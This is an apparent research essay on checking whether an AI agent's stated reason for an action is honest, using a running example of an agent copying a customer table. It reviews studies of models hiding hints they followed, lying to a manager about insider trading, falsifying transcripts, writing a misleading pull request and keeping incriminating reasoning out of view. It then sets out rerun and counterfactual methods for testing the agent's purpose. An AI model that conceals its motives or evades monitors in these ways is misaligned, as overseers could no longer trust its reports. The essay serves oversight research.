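An agent can also break a commitment even if the reason it gave was true. If it writes the report from the copy in cycle 7, it breaks its commitment that only the test suite would read the copy, even if it was thinking only of tests in cycle 2. The approver can object to the unapproved use without first settling what the copy was for. The operator could also have the system delete the copy automatically at the end of cycle 4. This would protect the data whatever the agent's purpose, but the reviewer would not learn whether the agent would have deleted the copy itself.

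An agent can also fill in the whole form while committing itself to very little. It might say that the copy would be unnecessary if the live database became a hundred times faster, which nobody expects. The approver therefore has to judge whether each condition could plausibly arise and whether anyone would notice if it did. Sato's automatic check cannot do this because it examines only the name of the action.

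### How asking for reasons changes what the agent does

A request for a reason becomes part of the agent's context, so asking can affect the choice as well as record it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example. Investigators asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to improve a prompt so that an older model, GPT-3.5, would get better at solving maths problems in general, and gave Kimi a set of problems for measuring its progress. Kimi often hardcoded this set, tailoring the prompt to those problems instead of improving the general method. It stopped hardcoding when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

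*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this as a sign of poor judgement rather than a deliberate attempt to game the score. That is plausible, since a reminder would help a model that had overlooked the problem. But Kimi could also tell from the question that somebody cared about hardcoding, and a model gaming the score on purpose might have stopped for that reason. Because the question named the unwanted behaviour, the result does not show that a general request for reasons would have had the same effect.

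An operator may welcome the change in behaviour, and Sato relies on a similar effect. An agent that repeats a refused request has to explain what has changed since the last attempt, and Sato expects the "cognitive discipline" of doing so to reduce pointless retries.

Agents might also learn what to write to get approval. Under the June version, a refusal must list the parts of the agent's declaration that, if different, would have led to approval. In one of Sato's examples, the agent learns that its next attempt needs a confidence of at least 0.75, although the draft's security considerations forbid revealing such thresholds. The agent could simply enter a higher number.

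Sato anticipates inflated confidence and adds a warning for it. The control program checks a window of at least ten requests and, by default, issues the warning if refusals and referrals to a human total more than 40% of the number of high-confidence declarations. If an agent declares high confidence in all ten requests and the system refuses five, the figure is 50% and the warning appears. But if inflated declarations get the agent's requests approved, there are few refusals and the warning would not appear.

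The effect on behaviour also matters to anyone who investigates the choice later. If the agent had to give a reason in cycle 2, that requirement was part of the context in which it asked for the copy. A reviewer who reruns the model without the requirement may see more or fewer requests for the copy for reasons unrelated to the report.

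## How can a rationale given at the time still be false?

The reason that the agent recorded in cycle 2, "faster tests", could mislead the approver in three ways.

The agent may have lied, writing "faster tests" because it had worked out that the report would need the data and expected the approver to refuse a copy for that purpose. Or it may have left out a reason that mattered. It did want faster tests, but it would have settled for the artificial sample without the note about its access ending, and it never mentioned the note. The remaining possibility is a motivated justification, an argument the agent builds to support a conclusion it already favours. If training had made the agent inclined to hold on to data, it might have overrated the time a copy would save, found fault with the artificial sample and concluded that the tests needed the whole table, in which case its request accurately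 reports that conclusion.

A false rationale may be a lie, a motivated justification or an omission, and the approver reads the same words in each case. The agent's chain of thought can expose a lie if the agent wrote its real plan there before giving a different reason. It helps less with a motivated justification, because the reasoning agrees with the stated reason. A reason the agent left out of the rationale may also be missing from the chain of thought.

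### Reasons left out

Omission is the easiest of these failures to study, because experimenters can supply the reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

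Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues of this kind could systematically sway models' answers without the models ever mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked code from the grading program. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

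Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the disclosure rate better than model size did. When a hint had swayed them, models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases if it was the user's opinion, but in only 35.5% if it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier.

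These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is classified. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classification methods to the same reasoning and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A more recent test of thirty models, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, could not reproduce the 2025 figure for DeepSeek R1. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, R1 seemed far more open than Chen and colleagues had reported, but when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged them, the result was close to the 2025 figure. It is therefore safer to compare rates within one study than between studies.

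The same test included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All thirty models still followed hints, although Anthropic had written that one of its newer models hardly did so in some settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly open about the hints it used, but the later GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. The experimenters could read only summaries of these newer models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

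All thirty models were also more likely to disclose a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still about 20 points after checks for two possible distortions. If this pattern carries over to agents, it is a problem for our approver, because the note about the access cut-off is true and useful. That makes it more like a correct hint than a misleading one, so the agent might act on it without mentioning it.

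A recorded rationale may omit more than a chain of thought does. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A rationale submitted for approval resembles a final answer, since the agent writes it for someone else after most of the thinking is over. In one transcript from the thirty-model test, DeepSeek R1 had to say what doctors should do about an 87-year-old woman who understood her situation and was refusing insulin. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly favoured respecting her refusal, but also noted that the leaked grading code accepted only the appointment of a legal guardian. In its final answer, it recommended a guardian, argued that this was prudent because she had no family, and did not mention the code.

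In many cases, models may leave out the acknowledgement for a duller reason than the suppression Young suggests. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that the statements in a chain of thought generally help to solve the problem, and that a model may omit a fact because mentioning it would not help. The hint nudges the reasoning at each step without becoming a step itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly argues that the hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. When models had more computing power for their answers, they mentioned hints far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

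For the approver, an incomplete rationale can be as misleading as an insincere one, but the remedy is different. If the form required a list of anything else in the agent's context that bore on the request, an agent that had left out the note for brevity might include it, but one that was hiding it would not. Asking the agent later is less promising. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted foreign reasoning into models' chains of thought and then asked them why their answers had changed. The models rarely mentioned the insertion, even when it was blatantly misaligned and had obviously caused the change.

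Models' written reasoning is more likely to include the reason for an answer when using that reason takes some working out. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) gave 11 models some hints that stated an answer and others that required a calculation to decode. With the simple hints, the rate at which models chose the hinted answer without explaining why was 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With the complex hints, that rate was at most 5 points above chance, and models that followed the hints wrote out the calculation.

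An agent could act on a simple thought, such as "My access ends in cycle 6, so I should keep a copy", without writing it down. A scheme that required it to compare several tables, estimate the size of the report and time the request would be more likely to appear in its chain of thought, but the agent could still leave the scheme out of the rationale it submits. Dhoot also found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently, and warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against the systems that monitor them.

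### Lies

Hint experiments seldom give a model much to gain from concealment, but a 2023 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn did. GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for a simulated company and received an insider tip about a merger. It traded on the tip, although its instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported the trade to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The model gave this post hoc rationale after the trade, but it could presumably have given the same false reason in advance.

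A more recent case involves a statement made before approval. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, always on a small scale and mostly to fool the automated scorer. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most serious examples, an agent wrote a malicious pull request (a proposal to change shared code) with a misleading description. Whoever must accept or reject a pull request is told by the description what the change is for, just as our agent's stated reason tells the approver why it wants the copy.

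A reviewer cannot count on the chain of thought to reveal such a lie. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a case that akulakov retells in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*. The model used macros in a script despite a rule against them, then added a line that had no function in the program except to declare that it had used none. An Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into words described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the chain of thought contained no such description. The tool's translations can be wrong, but the false line is visible in the script.

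OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and the evidence that it can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it was told to. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. An approver who has learned to trust one model's reasoning therefore has to assess the next model's reasoning separately.

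### Motivated justifications

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated justifications by training a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to do one thing and then instructing it to do the opposite. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. In one of five settings, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending, respectively, the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff and the larger but delayed payoff. Training took ten rounds, with about 230 examples in each setting. They then tested the model on about 60 new examples, with instructions that included a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

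As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and bent its principles more to fit what they were doing. One constitution required the model to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff and played down the larger one with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated), and the scores rose steadily during training. To check these scores, one researcher rated 50 examples by hand. The researcher's ratings matched Gemini's exactly in 27 examples and were within a point in 46.

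Howe and Carroll also asked an original copy of Llama 3 8B to judge whether each answer complied with the constitution. As training went on, there were more cases where it correctly rejected an answer on its own but approved it after also reading the reasoning. Gemini, a stronger model, made this mistake on no more than 2 of 60 examples, however long the training had lasted. But companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that altered reasoning can make AI judges more likely to approve work that failed.

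Howe and Carroll explain that an accurate record of an agent's reasoning can still mislead, because the reasoning itself may already have been biased towards a particular conclusion. They treat this bias as a separate question from faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer.

Suppose our agent considers four facts about the copy: it would save time, the artificial sample has gaps, the table contains personal data, and the team has a rule against unnecessary copies. Its training makes it give the first two a great deal of weight and read the rule narrowly. The chain of thought lists all four facts and the weight each received, but it omits the inclination that set those weights, because that was not among the facts the agent considered. A reader who checks whether the agent went through these steps will find that it did, and may trust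 the conclusion for that reason.

Howe and Carroll trained one model to prefer safe options and another to prefer risky ones, and each found arguments for its own preference when the constitution demanded the reverse. If an agent can argue equally fluently for either choice, its fluency is weak evidence of why it chose as it did. It would be more informative to check whether the agent would still find the artificial sample inadequate if it had no use for the data after cycle 6.

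These results may not generalise far. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and no developer would knowingly train a product entirely on behaviour that its instructions forbid. In the four advice settings, the instructions asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. When they told the model to follow the constitution strictly instead, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

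### What a harmless reason is worth

We can put a number on how much "faster tests" should reassure an approver who cannot rule out any of these failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the approver starts with a 10% probability that the agent has a hidden purpose. Of the agents without one, 95% give a harmless reason, and the others express themselves badly or say something that sounds alarming. Of the agents with a hidden purpose, 90% also give a harmless reason, whether they are lying, leaving something out or repeating a motivated justification. By Bayes' rule:

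P(hidden purpose, given a harmless reason) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.090 / 0.945 ≈ 0.095

In 1,000 requests, 90 agents with a hidden purpose and 855 without one would give a harmless reason. A harmless reason therefore lowers the probability of a hidden purpose only from 10% to about 9.5%, so the approver learns almost nothing. If agents with a hidden purpose disclosed it 80% of the time, only 20 of them would give a harmless reason, and the probability would fall to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

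The table repeats the calculation for other rates of disclosure. It also gives the probability of a hidden purpose when the agent's reason is not harmless.

| Share of agents with a hidden purpose that disclose it | Probability after a harmless reason | Probability after any other reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 28.6% | 7.7% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |

The first row represents a very capable liar, which gives harmless reasons even more reliably than an innocent agent does. In that case, a harmless reason slightly increases the probability of a hidden purpose, and a clumsy or alarming one is a sign of innocence. The 28.6% in the third row is the rate at which Young's models acknowledged hints in their final answers. This rate is probably too high for an agent that expects the approver to refuse an honest request, since most of those hints gave the models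 little reason to hide anything.

How often innocent agents give harmless reasons matters much less. Raising that rate from 95% to 100% would only lower the 9.5% to 9.1%. An approver therefore needs to know how often agents with a hidden purpose would admit to it, and can't learn this from any amount of experience with honest agents.

Checkable commitments, such as an end date for the copy, keep more of their value against a liar.

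### Training agents to report themselves

Developers can also try to get agents to disclose misbehavior more often. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published by OpenAI, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to file a report whenever they covertly misbehaved, without trying to make them honest in general or change their goals. For GPT-4.1, the share of test runs in which a harmful action succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%, and the agents filed almost no false reports during ordinary work. An approver whose agents reliably reported in this way could be more reassured by a request that came without a report.

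But Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind current models. Their main experiments also used misbehaviour that the agents were instructed to commit, although the habit of reporting carried over to some misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. The agents filed fewer reports when their instructions relabelled the forbidden task as routine compliance work. With a motivated justification, the agent does the same relabelling itself. If its reasoning has already classed the customer table as necessary test data, it will see no misbehaviour to report.

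Preparatory actions add a further difficulty. Lee and colleagues created their training examples with a labeller that knew the hidden task and could mark every step that served it. In cycle 2, only the agent could say whether there was a hidden task, and copying a table is not misbehaviour in itself. No one has yet shown that an agent trained on flagrant cases would report a step that is objectionable only because of what the agent plans to do five cycles later.

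## How is a decision rerun with the later goal removed?

To check the agent's stated reason for requesting the copy, a reviewer can put the model back in cycle 2, remove the report from its context and see how often it still asks. If it asks about as often as before, the request probably did not depend on the report. If it hardly ever asks, the report mattered, and "faster tests" was at best part of the reason.

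A goal-removal rerun has seven steps:

1. Restore the agent as it was at the decision point, with the same model version, settings, tools, transcript, files and stored tool results.
2. Rerun this unchanged version a few dozen times, to check that the restored agent still asks for the copy.
3. Find every trace of the report in the context, including instructions, memory, plans and earlier reasoning.
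4. Remove the report, then read through the edited context for leftovers and contradictions.
5. Make a control version, which keeps the report but has an edit of similar size to something that should not matter.
6. Decide what counts as asking for the copy, and resample the edited version and the control version equally often.
7. Compare the two action rates.

### Restoring the decision point

A rerun requires records that the operator saved in cycle 2. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the minimum as the transcript and snapshots of the file system. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that uses a fuller log to return an agent to an earlier step. For each call to the model, the log contains the messages, the model's settings, the descriptions of its tools and its response. For each use of a tool, it contains the inputs, the result and any error. To go back, the software feeds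 the agent these recorded responses instead of calling the model and the tools again, and restores the files from a saved version. At the chosen step, it makes a real call with exactly the messages the model received the first time. A reviewer needs to repeat this process a hundred times.

The rerun needs the same model version as the original decision, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If the provider has withdrawn the model that ran in cycle 2, a rerun on its successor shows only what the successor would do. An operator that uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping its own copy.

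Starting the agent again from cycle 1 is a poor substitute, because it may reach cycle 2 by another route. Models can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software is supposed to always pick the most probable word. Tools may also read data that have since changed, and retries alter how often a step runs (*Chronicle*, 2026). In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs from three systems of cooperating agents. The same failure recurred 67.97% of the time when they reran the whole task, and 80.78% of the time when they replayed the earlier steps from the record and ran only the rest live. All reruns used temperature zero, yet about a fifth of those with replayed history did not reproduce the failure.

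The remaining variation is not a problem, because resampling is meant to measure it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for editing an agent's context at a chosen step and rerunning the agent many times. The tool reports how often a replay reproduces the logged action, and it does not guarantee an exact repeat. The reviewer must restore the original context exactly but doesn't need the rerun to reproduce the original output.

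Live outside services are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the agent timed a test on the live database before it asked for the copy. The reviewer can feed the stored timing to every rerun, but in some reruns the agent may send a query that it never sent in the logged run, so there is no stored answer. The reviewer could send the query to today's database, but the data have changed since cycle 2. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that running a live tool on changed data answers a different question from rerunning the agent with a frozen response. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the missing result, which lets the rerun continue but adds a guess to the evidence.

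A hundred reruns of a decision to copy a customer table should not make a hundred real copies. Shah therefore uses imitation tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Luan and colleagues guarantee a faithful replay only if the operator has reset, isolated or restored everything relevant outside the agent.

Our reviewer's task is easier than most because each rerun can stop as soon as the agent asks for the copy or decides to do something else. If the agent doesn't look anything up first, no tools need to run.

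### Finding every trace of the goal

Besides the note in memory, the report may appear in the agent's standing instructions, in a plan from cycle 1, in a calendar entry that a tool returned, or in a file name. A search for the word "report" would miss a line such as "numbers for the board, cycle 7". A second model can read the whole context and mark anything that hints at the report, and a person can check its list. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists incomplete removal among the common mistakes in such experiments. If one mention survives, the agent may keep asking for the copy, and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the report did not affect the request.

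The reviewer should remove the chain of thought that led to the agent's request in cycle 2 and let the model write a new one. The old reasoning already concludes that the agent should ask for the table, so leaving it in would largely determine the result.

Plans from earlier cycles are harder to handle. Suppose the agent was thinking about the report in cycle 1 and wrote "get a local copy of the customer table" in its plan. Deleting every mention of the report leaves that line in place, and the agent will follow it in cycle 2. The agent made its choice in cycle 1, so the reviewer should rerun the model from that cycle. Similarly, if another agent knew about the report and told this one to get the copy, the reviewer should rerun the agent that gave the instruction.

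A deletion can also leave a visible gap, such as a list that jumps from item 3 to item 5. When Aditya and Gerson studied the motives of several open-weight models, they replaced a troubling legal document with a mundane one and left the file where it was. Our reviewer could likewise replace the note about the report with one about an office move in cycle 7. Even a careful edit can fail, because a model may infer the missing goal or detect that someone has altered its context.

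The rerun should keep the note that the agent's access ends in cycle 6. The note describes the agent's circumstances, and if the reviewer removed it along with the report, they couldn't tell which of the two had affected the decision.

### The control edit

Any edit may shift a model's behaviour a little, whatever the edit is about. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reasoned about moves on a grid. The experimenters added a neutral sentence that named no move at each of 240 points in the model's reasoning, and its preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases.

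Without a control edit, a reviewer might attribute a change in the decision to the report when any edit would have produced it. If the main edit deletes the note about the report, the control could delete a note of similar length about staff holidays. If the main edit adds a sentence about who will supply the report's data, the control could add one about who will supply photographs for the newsletter. Several controls are better than one, since any single control edit might itself affect the decision.

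Aditya and Gerson regard edits of this kind as by far their most effective way to check an explanation, but warn that it is hard to know what an edit changes. A control solves only part of this problem, because it shows how much the model reacts to editing in general, but not whether removing the report also removed something else, such as the only mention of the customer table.

### Three edits

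Deleting the report is only one possible edit. The reviewer can also leave the report in the context and change the facts around it.

| Edit | Change to the context | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the goal | Take out every trace of the report | Does the request depend on the report being in the context, for whatever reason? |
| Guarantee the outcome | Add that another team will supply the report's data | Did the agent ask because the report would otherwise lack data? |
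| Make the action useless for the goal | Add that the report will cover only customers who sign up after cycle 6 | Did the agent ask because it expected the copy to help with the report? |

An agent that wanted the copy only for the tests should ask for it about equally often in every version, while one that wanted it only for the report should ask less often after any of the edits. If the agent asked merely because the note about the report mentions the customer table, deleting the note will reduce its requests, but the other two edits probably will not. An agent that doubts whether the other team will deliver may go on asking despite the guarantee, but will have no reason to ask once the copy is useless for the report. An agent that likes to keep data in case they are useful later may keep asking after all three edits. To detect that purpose, the reviewer would have to change the note about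 access, for instance to say that access will continue.

What the agent does instead is also useful evidence. If the copy is useless for the report, an agent that cares about the report should look for another way to get the data, perhaps by asking for longer access. It has no need to do so if another team has guaranteed the data.

Guaranteeing the data best matches the definition of purpose used here, which depends on what the agent would do if the outcome were certain anyway. But the added sentence draws attention to the report, as does the sentence that makes the copy useless. Deletion avoids this, but does not distinguish a purpose from a passing influence. A reviewer can be more confident if all three edits support the same conclusion. If the agent had another sufficient reason for the request, the edits may have little effect until the reviewer also removes that reason, for example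 by stating that tests on the live database are now just as fast. Aditya and Gerson found a factor of this kind, which made a difference only after they had removed several stronger ones.

Investigators have used hypothetical questions on simpler programs too. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues consider a self-driving car that enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. The log fits a careful car that trusted the signal, a reckless car that ignored the risk, and a malicious car that was looking for a chance to crash. Two questions distinguish them. The first is whether a different signal could have made the car stay where it was, and the answer is yes only for the careful car. The second is whether the car would have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into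 its path, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. The answer is yes only for the malicious car.

Judson and colleagues distinguish "might" questions, which ask whether the program would do something in at least one situation of a given kind, from "would" questions, which ask whether it would do so in all of them. Their tool translates the program's code into logic and proves the answer. It keeps everything before the critical moment as logged, and lets the investigator "wave a magic wand" to change the facts at that moment without explaining how they came to be different. The reviewer of our agent does the same by editing the agent's memory in cycle 2. But the reviewer samples the agent's behaviour instead of proving the answer, so the result is the rate at which the agent takes a given action.

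### A goal that arrived after the action

Suppose the agent had no note about the report in its memory at cycle 2, and a manager first mentioned the report in cycle 5. The context of cycle 2 would then contain no goal to delete. Rerunning cycle 2 would show how often the agent asks for the copy without the goal, but there would be no rate with the goal to compare it to.

Nobody had assigned the report when the agent made the request, so the agent could have made the request for that purpose only if it expected such a report. The reviewer should therefore check the context of cycle 2 for anything that would have let the agent expect one. For example, the files might show that the company had asked for a customer report at the end of every previous year. The reviewer could remove those old reports, or add that the company has stopped producing them, and rerun the model. If the action rate falls,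 the agent may have been preparing for a report it expected. If the context contains no such clue, the agent cannot have had this report in mind, even if the copy later proved useful.

The model might still have sought the data for some unspecified future use. A model can learn that habit in training, and no edit to the context will remove it.

The reverse experiment, inserting the report into the context of cycle 2, would show whether knowing about the report would have made the agent more likely to ask, but not why the agent asked without knowing about it.

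The order of events therefore matters, and the reviewer should take it from the saved context, not from anyone's memory. A goal that was in a manager's calendar in cycle 1 but reached the agent only in cycle 5 counts as a later goal.

### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose that the reviewer runs each version 100 times. In the control version, which still contains the report, the agent asks for the copy 62 times. With the report deleted, it asks 58 times. The difference is 4 percentage points, but another 200 reruns would give a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n reruns of each version is:

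1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 0.62, 0.58 and 100, this comes to about 0.14, so the difference is 4 points, plus or minus about 14. The true effect of deleting the report could be anywhere from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 10, so the reviewer cannot conclude that the report made no difference.

Now suppose the agent asks only 9 times after the deletion. The difference is 53 points, plus or minus about 11. Even at the low end of that range, deleting the report reduces requests by 42 points, which is far too much to attribute to chance.

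Small effects need many more reruns. The number required for each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the reviewer needs roughly 385 reruns per version. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

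Rare actions make the comparison harder to interpret. If the agent asks in 4 of 100 control reruns and in none after the deletion, the report may have been essential, but even if the deletion had no effect, all four requests would fall in the same version about one time in eight. The simple margin of error is also unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, so Shah uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate there. For 9 requests in 100, it runs from about 5% to 16%.

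The count also depends on what the reviewer accepts as the same action. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that comparing tool names alone can miss a changed decision. Our agent would use the same copying tool for the full customer table and for the small artificial sample, but only the full table would help with the report. The reviewer should settle such cases and choose the main edit before seeing the results, because someone who tries twenty harmless edits can expect about one to pass the 5% test by luck.

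### From the rates to the logged request

A fall from 62% to 9% shows that the report makes this agent much more likely to ask for the copy in this situation. But the reviewer is asking about the one request in the log, and the agent might have made that request anyway, since it asks in 9% of reruns without the report.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. Here, it is the probability that the agent would not have made the logged request without the report. Two rates do not determine this probability, but they do limit it:

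max(0, p₁ − p₂) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₂) / p₁

The limits can be worked out from 100 hypothetical runs with the report. The agent asks in 62 of them, and would have asked in 58 of them without the report. If all 58 are among the 62, then 4 of the 62 requests needed the report, or about 6%. If all 42 runs in which the agent would not have asked without the report are among the 62, then 42 of the 62 requests needed it, or about 68%. The two rates are compatible with either figure and with anything in between.

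At most 9 of the 62 requests would have happened anyway, so at least 53, or about 85%, depended on the report. All 62 may have depended on it, so the range is about 85% to 100%.

The limits assume what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, meaning that nothing else affects both whether the report is present and whether the agent asks. The reviewer decides whether the report is present in a rerun, so this assumption is reasonable as long as the edit changed nothing else that mattered. The limits also assume that the logged run was an ordinary run from the restored context. Finally, the calculation treats the two rates as exact, but each comes from 100 reruns, and allowing for chance, the 85% could be as low as about 72%.

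If we also assume that the report never makes the agent less likely to ask in any run, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit of the range. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may well fail here, because in some runs thinking about the report could remind the agent that it is dealing with personal data and discourage it from asking.

American courts have often used a related rule, holding a defendant responsible if exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm. If the risk has more than doubled and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity must be above 50%. Tian and Pearl point out that the rule is conservative, because the probability can also be above 50% when the risk has not doubled. In the second case, the report multiplies the rate of requests by 6.9, which passes the rule. In the first case, it multiplies the rate by only 1.07,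 which fails, but the probability that the logged request needed the report could still be as high as 68%.

The note about the report may have been necessary only because it named the customer table, in which case its necessity doesn't show that the report was the purpose of the action. To check this, a reviewer can repeat the calculation with the rates from the guarantee edit, which leaves the name in place.

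### Holding the randomness fixed

The range is wide in the first case because each fresh rerun has its own randomness, so the reruns do not show what the logged run itself would have done without the report. If the reviewer could remove the report and keep the randomness the same, a single rerun would show this.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a procedure known as the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software draws a random number from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

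next token = the token v with the largest value of log p(v) + u(v)

Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability. But all the randomness is now in the numbers u(v), which the software can save and reuse.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent's decision depends only on whether the next token is "copy" or "test", and that the random numbers in cycle 2 were 1.0 for "copy" and 0.3 for "test".

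| Context | Probability of "copy" | Total for "copy" | Total for "test" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the report | 62% | 0.52 | −0.67 | copy |
| Without it, if the rate falls to 58% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.57 | copy |
| Without it, if the rate falls to 9% | 9% | −1.41 | 0.21 | test |

With the randomness held fixed, this run still ends in a request if the rate falls only to 58%, but not if it falls to 9%.

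Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the numbers later, so the software need not store a number for every token in the vocabulary. This adds almost no overhead. Reusing only the initial seed is not enough, because the edited text may contain a different number of tokens, and the random numbers would then no longer line up.

They tried the method on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, which had written a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. When they used new randomness, the story soon diverged from the original. When they reused the original randomness, it began with the same words, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, whereas Lyra had lost everything for gold. Changing only the name still altered the plot,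 which is another reason to include a control edit.

Most operators will not have saved the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw, for each token in the logged text, random numbers that would have led the model to write it. Many sets of numbers would have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterparts instead of one. The reviewer also needs the model's probabilities for every token, which commercial providers may not supply.

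Working backwards requires an assumption about how the software drew its tokens. The Gumbel-max trick is one way to draw from a set of probabilities, but other methods would draw each token at the same rate and produce different counterparts when the decision is rerun. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their choice partly because the trick has long been used in models of human decisions. With the trick, the software switches to another token only if that token has become more probable relative to the original one. In a choice between two tokens, this has the same effect as monotonicity, so the probability of necessity takes its lowest possible value.

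In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to this preference for similarity. He gives an example of two ways of drawing an answer that produce identical rates, even though a different prompt would certainly have changed the answer under one and certainly not under the other. He argues that a language model is meant to be random, so we can't learn from the logged run what would have followed a different prompt. In his view, the right procedure is to run the model again on the edited prompt, which anyone with access can do. The probability that the logged request would not have happened is then the share of edited reruns without a request.

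The table applies both approaches to the running example.

| Requests per 100 reruns, with and without the report | Lowest possible probability of necessity | With the same luck (Gumbel-max, two tokens) | With fresh luck | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 and 58 | 6% | 6% | 42% | 68% |
| 62 and 9 | 85% | 85% | 91% | 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters when removing the goal has a large effect, but when the effect is small, the answer depends mostly on the method. The reviewer should then leave open whether the agent would have made the logged request without the goal of producing the report. Fresh reruns are usually better for a question about purpose, because the reviewer wants to know what the agent tends to do for the sake of the report, and a method that favours the original action could hide a real effect.

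Keeping the randomness fixed is more useful for tracing what happens after an action. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, did this with an agent that configures a mobile phone network. They changed the operator's request, reused the agent's random numbers and replaced the network with a simplified simulator, whose hidden conditions they estimated from the log. Their "real" network was a more detailed simulation, so they could check their predictions against what would have happened under the same conditions. Their average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, against 0.28 for a fresh run on the detailed network.

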